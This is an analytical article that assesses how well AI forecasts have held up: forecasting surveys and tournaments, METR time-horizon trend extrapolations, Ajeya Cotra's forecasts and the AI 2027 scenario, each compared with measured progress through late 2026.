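The survey also included four yes-or-no questions about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 65% chance that the autonomy rating would rise from low to medium, a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would do the same, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three rose. The fourth question had no answer because OpenAI dropped its category, persuasion. The average Brier score for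 the three medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, but three questions are too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy.

OpenAI would raise the weapons rating if a model either helped an expert invent a new kind of threat or gave meaningful help to someone with basic training. Many forecasters argued that the first was unlikely, and they were apparently right. The forecast was wrong because they underestimated the second, which was enough to raise the rating.

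Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. On RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, about 86% of the ranges contained it, so people were slightly too cautious. The share was 70% for Cybench and only 58% for revenue. Fewer than half of the respondents gave a usable range, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but neither group was clearly more accurate. On the benchmark questions, the average accuracy score was −0.014 for people with short timelines and +0.059 for the others. Scores on the leaderboard ran from about −6 to 2, so a difference this small could easily be chance.

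The AI Futures Project, which helped to run the survey, suggests that accurate benchmark forecasts from a group with a median date of 2030 for human-level AI would "naively" put it on track for that year. The qualifier is needed because people with later dates forecast the benchmarks just as well. Forecasters can agree about next year's scores but disagree about how much those scores matter. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects human-level AI to take decades. They disagree largely over whether benchmarks are a good guide to how close human-level AI is.

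Some of the best-known forecasters did well. Ajeya Cotra came third, and Jonas Vollmer and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project came 10th and 16th. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, came 41st overall, but eighth among the 138 people who answered before o3. Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, and Larsen and Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench. All three had expected faster progress on those tests than occurred.

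### Superforecasters and specialists

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 contest allows a direct comparison between subject experts and people who are good at forecasting in general. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 89 experts and 80 superforecasters spent four months making predictions and trying to persuade one another, with rewards for accuracy and useful arguments. They last revised their predictions on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released.

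By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that came true.

| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
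| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Specialists were less wrong than superforecasters about all four results, but they too thought each one unlikely. The results aren't independent, because they all depended on how fast language models improved. All four involved answering questions or solving problems, and none required an agent to use tools over a long task.

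The specialists' advantage may come from a tendency to expect rapid progress in their own field, rather than from knowing more about AI. Whether that tendency makes their forecasts more accurate would depend on how fast the field is moving. In green technology, experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but they were further from the truth. For 2024, the median expert predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million, while the actual figure was 0.01 million.

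Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, as Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple methods, assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. Many questions were about rare events or things that change slowly, which suits both methods. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but it also failed to beat extending the trend.

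Superforecasters earned their reputation in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, which Kokotajlo (2019) reviews in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Its questions were about world affairs, where assuming little change is often sensible. The same assumption would have led to very inaccurate forecasts about AI benchmarks after 2022.

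### The expert panel's forecasts about agents

Few questions in the institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), have final answers yet, but some early results are already informative.

The panel forecast a score of 14% on very hard coding problems for 2026, but AI reached 33% soon after the forecast. This underestimate is less dramatic than it looks, because the set had only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Earlier models had already solved three between them, though no single model had solved more than one.

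The panel's forecast of an 80% time horizon of about 3.5 hours at the end of 2026 is a clearer case. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. By then, most of the growth the panel expected by December had already happened.

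The panel's forecasts implied that horizons would double about every seven months. METR's published doubling time for models since 2023 was then 4.3 months. At that rate, horizons would have grown from 1.5 hours to almost six by the end of the year. A forecaster who simply extended METR's trend would have given a much higher number than the typical expert or superforecaster.

Superforecasters no longer seem more cautious about AI than experts. In LEAP's late-2025 survey, experts usually expected more progress when the two groups disagreed. By spring 2026, the median superforecaster's date for agents completing eight-hour tasks with 80% success was two years earlier than the median expert's. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will matter by 2040, superforecasters had raised their average by 0.39 points in nine months, about twice as much as experts had. One would expect this shift from people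 who learn from their misses, but it doesn't show that their new forecasts are right.

LEAP's panellists have also forecast human-level AI, using a demanding definition. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if that happens, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters said 2047. The panel's opinion will settle the question, so it lacks the main advantage of a scored contest, an outcome that doesn't depend on what forecasters think.

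### Interim results for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated their survey for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and uplift, meaning how much faster people work with AI. Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, opened matching markets on some of the questions. The prices below are from March 2026 and reflect the beliefs of Manifold's traders, which may differ from those of the survey's respondents.

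| Question for the end of 2026 | Likeliest range in March | Middle of the traders' forecast | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 170 to 175 (29%) | About 172 | 174 |
| Doubling time of METR's time horizon | Under 3.5 months (36%) | About 3.9 months | 3.6 months |

The first market, Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, looks very accurate so far. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026. A stronger model could still raise the record above 175 before the year ends, and Epoch AI could revise the scale.

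The second is harder to settle, because the 3.6-month figure comes from the new tasks in METR's November update. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* counts a new set of tasks only if it is a clear successor and about as difficult as the old one at each task length. Someone will have to judge whether the November tasks qualify.

The traders had an advantage over people who answered in January because they had seen two more months of results. Those months mattered because by early March, Cotra's own January forecast of time horizons already looked clearly too low, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

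### Who enters, and what they are asked

AI Digest's respondents were volunteers, mostly followers of a website about AI progress, so their accuracy is poor evidence of how well AI researchers or investors would have done. LEAP recruits experts itself, which avoids part of this problem, but those it invites still choose whether to take part.

The scored forecasts also cover short periods. By the time of the reviews, 42 Metaculus questions and 134 persuasion tournament questions had no usable answer, and the tournament's next group of questions comes due in 2030. Accuracy over one year may not carry over to forecasts twenty years out. In the persuasion tournament, short-term accuracy was almost uncorrelated with forecasters' beliefs about risks later in the century, so the best forecasters didn't agree on a long-term view that others could adopt.

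Organisers favour benchmarks because they are easy to score. RE-Bench, for example, consists of tidy problems with quick feedback, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once. Correctly forecasting a RE-Bench score is an achievement, but it doesn't show that anyone can predict when agents will do a researcher's job. Scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey also tend to rise together, so the forecasts were not five separate tests of skill.

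Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they had fewer reliable figures to extrapolate from. Better data on real work would help, and the 2026 survey's questions on uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up people's work, are a start.

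## Forecasts that extend a measured trend

Few forecasters in the scored contests did better than someone who assumed that the current trend would continue. For agents, people most often extend the trend in METR's time horizon. The calculation is quick, but the forecaster has to choose which years of data to extend, and that choice can move the predicted date by years.

### Fitting the line and extending it

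METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon (the length of task, in human time, that it finishes half the time) against the model's release date. Steady doubling gives a straight line on such a chart:

log h = a + b × date

The doubling time is log 2 divided by the slope b. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, fitted this line to leading models from 2019 to early 2025 and found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. To find when the horizon will reach some longer length H, a forecaster multiplies the doubling time D by the number of doublings still to come:

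wait = D × log₂(H / h)

A trend forecast depends far more on the slope than on any single measurement. For example, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* gives OpenAI's o1 a horizon of 39 minutes. A month of full-time work, about 167 hours, is 257 times as long. That is eight doublings, which would take 4.8 years at 218 days each. If o1's true horizon were only half as long, reaching one month would take another 0.6 years, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would take another 4.8.

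The slope of the trend depends on the period it covers. A long period includes more models, so one lucky result matters less, but some of those models, such as GPT-2, were built very differently from current ones. A short period better reflects how companies train models now, but it includes few models. METR had only six from 2024 and 2025 when it first published. In January, METR (2026) reported doubling times of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. At those rates, horizons would grow about 3.6-fold, sevenfold and 17-fold in a year, respectively.

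### How the line would have done since February 2025

The table extends the 59-minute horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) at two rates to show what a trend forecast would have predicted. METR's headline figure at the time was a doubling every seven months, and a doubling every four months was a fast estimate based on the most recent models. The measurements use METR's current tasks, except for GPT-6 Astra's, which comes from the newer tasks of November 2026.

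| Model | Released | Predicted, 7-month doubling | Predicted, 4-month doubling | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 1.2 h | 1.3 h | 2.0 h (1.2–3.4) |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 1.7 h | 2.5 h | 3.6 h (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 2.4 h | 4.7 h | 5.3 h (2.8–12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 3.0 h | 7.1 h | 12 h (5.3–66) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | about 6 h | about 24 h | about a work week |

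The seven-month forecast was too low every time, and from GPT-5 onwards it fell clearly below METR's intervals. The four-month forecast stayed inside the intervals but below every central estimate. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, horizons doubled about 3.6 times in just over eleven months, or once every 96 days. That is 2.2 times as fast as the seven-month forecast and 1.3 times as fast as the four-month one. Given the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, the doubling time could have been anywhere from 57 to 142 days.

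The starting value is also uncertain, but this matters less than it seems. Kwa and colleagues note that most of the error comes from which tasks are in the set, and an unusually easy set raises the horizons of old and new models together. The backtest covers only 19 months, so it shows that the long trend predicted this period poorly, but not that recent trends are usually better.

### METR's dates for month-long tasks

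In March 2025, METR projected that AI would reach a 50% horizon of one month between late 2028 and early 2031 (an 80% interval), with a central estimate of late 2029. If growth instead followed the 2024–2025 trend, METR put the chance of reaching it in 2027 or early 2028 at 50%. The next table shows the same calculation with newer figures.

| Starting point | Doubling time | Month-long horizon |
|---|---|---|
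| Claude Opus 4.6, 12 h | 7 months | April 2028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 12 h | 131 days | June 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 12 h | 89 days | January 2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra, about 40 h | 3.6 months | Spring 2027 |

Most of these dates are more than two years before METR's central estimate. Even if growth slowed to the old doubling time of seven months, the horizon would pass the one-month mark before METR's interval begins. METR's earliest date would be right only if the doubling time after GPT-6 Astra lengthened to about a year.

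METR warned that its interval, late 2028 to early 2031, left out most of its uncertainty. The interval came from a sensitivity test that covered noise in the past data, but not the chance that growth would speed up or slow down, or that the trend would not carry over to real work. Readers who quoted the interval as METR's full range of belief misinterpreted it.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* made a shorter-range prediction that two to four more years of the measured trend would produce agents capable of "a wide range of week-long tasks", which meant March 2027 at the earliest. GPT-6 Astra reached a horizon of about a work week in September 2026, six months before that. It is debatable whether half the software tasks in METR's set amount to a "wide range", since the same models did badly on METR's judgement tasks.

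### An early miss and a late one

Forecasters who expected a sharp break from the trend were too optimistic in 2025. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for an 8-hour horizon by August 2025. The arguments were that companies would greatly scale up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and would get much larger training runs to work. GPT-5, released that month, had a measured horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt had not called 8 hours the most likely outcome, so the result is stronger evidence against those arguments than against his judgment.

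He then lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. He also predicted that horizons would double about every 170 days for the next two years, reaching two weeks around the start of 2028. On that path, the best horizon in September 2026 would have been about 12 hours, less than a third of what METR found.

Part of his evidence was that growth seemed to have returned to its historical rate after a one-time jump with o3. On METR's original tasks, the horizon grew slowly between o3 and GPT-5, at a rate of one doubling every 204 days. On METR's revised tasks, the rate for the same two models was one doubling every 137 days. Two noisy measurements can't establish a growth rate, and most of the apparent slowdown disappeared when METR changed the tasks.

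Ajeya Cotra made the opposite error in January 2026, with a forecast that was too low. The leading model then had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by December. Cotra raised the median to 24 hours because recent growth might be faster, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. METR's staff were about as cautious. In an informal poll in late 2025, ten of them gave an average chance of 29% that the longest reported horizon would pass 32 hours by the end of 2026, assuming METR still reported a comparable figure.

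By 5 March Cotra had called her forecast much too conservative. Of METR's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months, and she guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. Her January median was too low, and GPT-6 Astra's work-week horizon is around her 80th percentile. Her March guess may turn out slightly high, since doubling every 3.6 months from GPT-6 Astra's horizon gives roughly 80 hours by 31 December.

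Her January forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index was also too low, though by less. The record score was 154 and rising 15.5 points a year, so she predicted 169. The record had reached 174 by November, a pace ratio of 1.3 with seven weeks left in the forecast period.

### Ten milestones, scored in August

Cotra also chose ten concrete tasks in January, two in each of five areas. She gave about an 80% chance that AI could do the easier task in each area by the end of 2026, and about 20% for the harder one. She scored them on 13 August, using two AI models for much of the checking.

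| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Clearly not met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not met |
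| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably met | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Met | Write a paper that a top journal would publish | Ambiguous |

Several AI systems got perfect scores at the Olympiad in July. It is unclear whether the prediction about a journal paper came true. Agents had settled more than a dozen open questions by then, but several people doubted that the agents could explain the results well enough to write the paper unaided. Cotra had been thinking mainly about the mathematics and considered the prediction surpassed in spirit.

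In event planning, by contrast, Cotra could find no clear case of an agent organising a whole party, although every component seemed to be available. Her two AI graders disagreed about whether it had probably happened. Perhaps nobody had wanted to pay for the setup, though that explanation is less convincing for weddings, where a company could make money from a reliable planner. Cotra blames weak reliability and judgement, which cause more problems over a long project with many suppliers and guests. Unlike a theorem, which a proof checker can confirm at once, a wedding plan may contain an error that the couple discovers only on the day, such as a caterer having the wrong date.

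She concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The table supports this only loosely. Her probabilities implied that four of the five easier tasks and one of the harder ones would be met by December. With four and a half months left, three of the easier tasks had been met or probably met, along with arguably one of the harder ones. So her forecasts were already close to well calibrated, and the remaining months could only add successes. She had also picked tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to suit AI.

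### The biological-anchors model of 2020

Cotra's best-known forecast, her 2020 biological-anchors model, extended trends in the inputs to AI instead of its abilities. She estimated how much computation would be needed to train a human-level system, using biological comparisons such as the human brain or all the animal brains in evolutionary history. She then projected how fast companies would gain "effective compute", which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently their algorithms use it. The forecast was the date when effective compute would reach the required amount, which fell in the 2050s.

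Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares these projections with data from Epoch AI. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast the price of computation would fall, which in 2020 required foreseeing the data-centre boom. But she expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and they became about 200% more efficient. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, she projected that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

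If human-level AI needed a trillion times the effective compute available in 2020, reaching that level would take about 22 years at the predicted growth rate and 12 at the actual one. When the writer John Crox put the updated figures into Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. Human-level AI has not arrived, so only the inputs can be checked so far.

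Cotra had written that she spent the least time on the algorithmic progress part. Her main source covered six image-recognition models and found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, which implies gains of 68% a year. She reduced this figure because she expected slower progress on broad abilities than on a narrow test that many researchers were trying to beat. Later research suggested the reverse, since an easy, old test leaves less room for improvement than the hardest current problems do. Her model was also overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for such quantities. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely.

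### The long trend, the recent trend or a rising curve

The best argument for the long trend is that the recent speed-up may be temporary. In 2025 METR said that training models to act as agents might have given horizons a one-time boost, after which growth would slow, though it thought such training more likely to keep growth above the 2019–2024 trend. Training computation had also grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2, an increase that gets harder to repeat as costs rise. Both concerns are reasonable for 2028 or 2030, but no slowdown had appeared by November 2026, when METR's newest doubling time was 3.6 months.

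The speed-up is probably not only an artifact of METR's tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on dozens of other benchmarks, also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. Nguyen and Fithian found that models could move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one unusually easily, so a trend line that starts with GPT-4 probably overstates later growth. But the horizons since Claude 3.7 Sonnet are all longer than 30 minutes, and they grew even faster.

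Some forecasters argue that even the recent trend line is too flat. An AI that could do any task people can do would have an infinite horizon, so if one is ever built, growth must at some point become faster than exponential, though this argument doesn't establish when. METR compared curves on data up to March 2025 and found that a plain exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed time.

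A more specific argument is that AI now speeds up AI research. METR predicted in 2025 that the speedup would become substantial once horizons reached tens of hours. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators with access to internal data found that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval for this estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with AI probably responsible for most of the gain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

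In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast. Improving them takes both labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff reported informally. If faster research keeps producing better AI researchers, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. The AI Futures Model simulates a similar feedback loop in more detail.

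The estimate of ten is very uncertain, as Cotra says, and the loop need not continue, because each new idea takes more work than the last. Public time horizons do not yet show acceleration either. From Claude Opus 4.6 to GPT-6 Astra, the implied doubling time is about four months, slightly longer than over the previous year. However, the two measurements come from different tasks, and the interval on the first is so wide that it could easily hide a real acceleration.

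The recent trend is the best starting point for forecasts of up to about a year on well-specified software tasks. A sensible range would use a doubling every seven months as its slow end and leave a real chance of doubling more often than every three months. The range should widen quickly for longer forecasts, because nobody knows how long companies can keep increasing computation or how much AI will speed up its own development.

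The time horizon may also stop being a useful measure before the trend breaks, because long projects are easier to divide than short tasks. Teams routinely split a month-long project into parts, but an hour of debugging is hard to share. Cotra points out that agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size by dividing them up, although she doubts that this would fully work, since planning the division could itself take months. Greenblatt expects horizons to lose most of their meaning once agents finish month-long tasks 80% of the time. That would happen in spring 2028 if the 80% horizon grew from Claude Opus 4.6's 70 minutes at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months.

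## Year-by-year scenarios and how far reality has kept pace

A scenario forecast is a dated story about many developments at once, whereas extending a trend gives a date for one ability. Forecasters start from the present, guess what the next few months will bring, and build each later period on the one before. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own programming early in 2027. By the end of that year it has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at nearly all mental work.

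In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team hadn't found any good scenarios that followed events all the way through. Kokotajlo gives another reason to write one in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026): writing out every step can show that an outcome is more plausible than it seemed, or that the plot has holes nobody can fix. But a long scenario will almost certainly be wrong somewhere, so graders have to score it piece by piece. If it has 30 independent details and each is 90% likely, the chance that all of them are right is about 4%.

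### Why the story is faster than its authors expected

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median date for the "intelligence explosion", when AI starts improving AI very rapidly, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Other team members' medians ranged from the late 2020s to the early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that fast.

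The most likely year can easily come before the median year. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 17% in 2028, 13% in 2029 and 45% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%.

In mid-2025, the timeline models for AI 2027 gave roughly a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. If nothing dramatic happens that year, many people will say that the forecast failed, partly because of its title, but those probabilities don't support that conclusion.

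### The agents of 2025 and 2026

The table compares the story's main predictions about agents, and two related ones, with the outcomes. The verdicts for 2025 come from the AI Futures Project's own grading in February 2026. Those for 2026 draw on a second grading in August, published with new forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

| Period | Prediction | Verdict |
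|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Companies advertise agents as personal assistants, but few people use them | Right; ChatGPT agent, released in July, struggled to find users |
| Mid-2025 | Coding agents work more like employees and take instructions through Slack or Teams | Mostly right; Claude Code was earning over $500 million a year by September, but few people used agents through Slack or Teams |
| Mid-2025 | Agents look impressive but often bungle tasks | Broadly right; coding agents may have been slightly more reliable |
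| Late 2025 | The leading company has an agent that is great at helping with AI research | Partly right; agents helped a lot with code and much less with the rest |
| Late 2025 | Rivals are three to nine months behind the leader | Too long; the gap was two months at most |
| Early 2026 | AI automates much of the leading company's coding | Right, in the authors' view |
| Mid-2026 | China merges its AI projects into one national effort | No sign of it |
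| Mid-2026 | The leading company is secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled staff | Probably wrong |

This is a good record, though the first few predictions were fairly easy. AI 2027 was published in April 2025, only a few months before its "mid-2025" predictions, and it acknowledges that its description of the written rules that shape a model's behaviour was already true. Its authors also graded their own predictions, and phrases like "more like employees" are vague enough to allow generous grading.

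In the early-2026 chapter of AI 2027, OpenBrain's agent solved well-specified programming problems very quickly but did badly at simple long tasks, such as playing an unfamiliar video game. AI 2027 compared it to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management. That is a fair description of the agents METR tested in November, which could finish a week of well-specified work but fell short on tasks needing judgement.

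### How the authors got 65%

The project calculated pace ratios for the numerical predictions. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%, a ratio of about 0.19. By the end of 2025, the best score was 80.9%, so more than two-thirds of the predicted gain had occurred within half a year of the predicted date.

A pace ratio can also compare how long something was predicted to take with how long it took. In the story, the leading AI companies are worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI, worth $300 billion in April, reached $500 billion around October. That took about six months instead of two, a pace of roughly one-third. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at a rate of about $20 billion a year compared with the predicted $18 billion.

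The 15 individual predictions had an average ratio of 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. The project preferred to average within each category first and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66%, and it used 65% as the headline. Averaging by category lowers the result because it gives computing less weight. For example, if the seven computing predictions all had a ratio of 1 and the other eight averaged 0.53, the overall mean would be 0.75. If computing were instead one of five equally weighted categories, the mean would be (1 + 4 × 0.53)/5, or 0.62. The project's third figure, 84%, is the median of the individual ratios. It is higher than the mean because a few very low ratios, such as 0.19, pull down the mean but hardly affect the median.

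The authors defend the lower figure by saying they were more sure about how much computing power companies would have than about how capable it would make AI. That reason is sensible, and the choice made their own scenario look less accurate. Still, anyone who quotes 65% should know that equally simple arithmetic gives 84%.

In the story, the move from automated coding to superintelligence takes up most of 2027, or roughly months 21 to 32 after publication. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 gives months 32 to 49, or December 2027 to May 2029. After adjusting for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and research staff, the project arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

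The August grading put the pace at 70% to 90%. Some of that increase may come from the authors' decision to drop the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, their biggest numerical error was about how much the public would notice AI. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no progress, and they now wonder whether it was the wrong measure.

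### The time-horizon grade and the faulty graph

The February grading gave two pace ratios for METR's 80% time horizon, 1.04 and 0.66, because it compared the same measurements with two different predicted curves.

The ratio of 1.04 comes from a typical run of the timeline model that the authors built alongside the story, one that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. But the graph they published in 2025 contained an error, and its curve rose faster than that run. Measured against the graph, the ratio is 0.66.

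The 1.04 figure is the better test of the model's reasoning, but 0.66 is the fairer score for the public prediction. The graph was what people saw, and forecasters shouldn't get to correct a forecast after the results are in.

### What METR found at Anthropic

In November 2026, the evidence began to point the other way. METR had spent eleven weeks, from August to October, assessing Anthropic. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held around 15 interviews and examined data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

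That interval doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this lower figure may arise because the data understate how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The benchmarks are also close to saturation.

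METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used these findings to estimate a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI (80% of a 0.9 increase is 0.72). In *AI 2027*, AI reaches that speed-up in about April 2027, so by this estimate Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario.

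The 1.7 figure covers all AI progress, including gains from more computing power. The story's 1.9 figure for the end of 2026 covers only software research. If software research accounts for half of all progress, speeding it up 1.9-fold speeds up the total only about 1.45-fold.

The authors had not expected this. In forecasts published less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people were surprised. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's models may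 already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research in July.

The 80% is the least supported number in the calculation, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that the true share is below half. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, in addition to the computing power used to train the final model. If AI makes researchers faster, a company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, and some of the acceleration then comes from the extra experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, though he thinks the conclusion holds for other formulas.

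If AI's share is less than half, its speed-up is below about 1.45. By the rough conversion above, that would put Anthropic on schedule or slightly behind, rather than five months ahead. AI arguably also deserves credit for experiments that were worth running only because it had made researchers faster. Counting them would raise AI's share but would not change METR's estimate of the overall pace.

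### How progress can be both behind and ahead

The February and November results cover different periods and different things. The February assessment covered 2025, and the acceleration METR measured began only around October of that year. The February average also included company valuations, benchmarks and computing power across the industry, whereas the five-month lead concerns one quantity at one company.

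That quantity had been among the slowest in both earlier gradings. Since publishing the story, the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025, so by February they thought reality had only just reached the story's starting point. In August it was still far behind their other measures. It then went from last place to five months ahead because of a single report. Some of that jump must be real acceleration, but much of it probably reflects how little anyone outside the companies knew about AI's effect on research.

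The result is different again for the time horizon, where the scenario is about a year ahead of reality. The model run that scored 1.04 in February projected an 80% horizon of about three work weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon was probably four to eight hours in September. Reaching 120 hours would take four or five more doublings, which would last until the winter of 2027–28 at METR's latest rate of 3.6 months each. The new tasks make the comparison rough, but a year is a large gap.

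### How the authors' dates moved

During 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their predicted dates later, and during 2026 they moved them earlier. The milestones in the table differ slightly. An Automated Coder is an AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for that work. A Superhuman AI Researcher meets the equivalent standard for the whole research staff, so it is harder to build.

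| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
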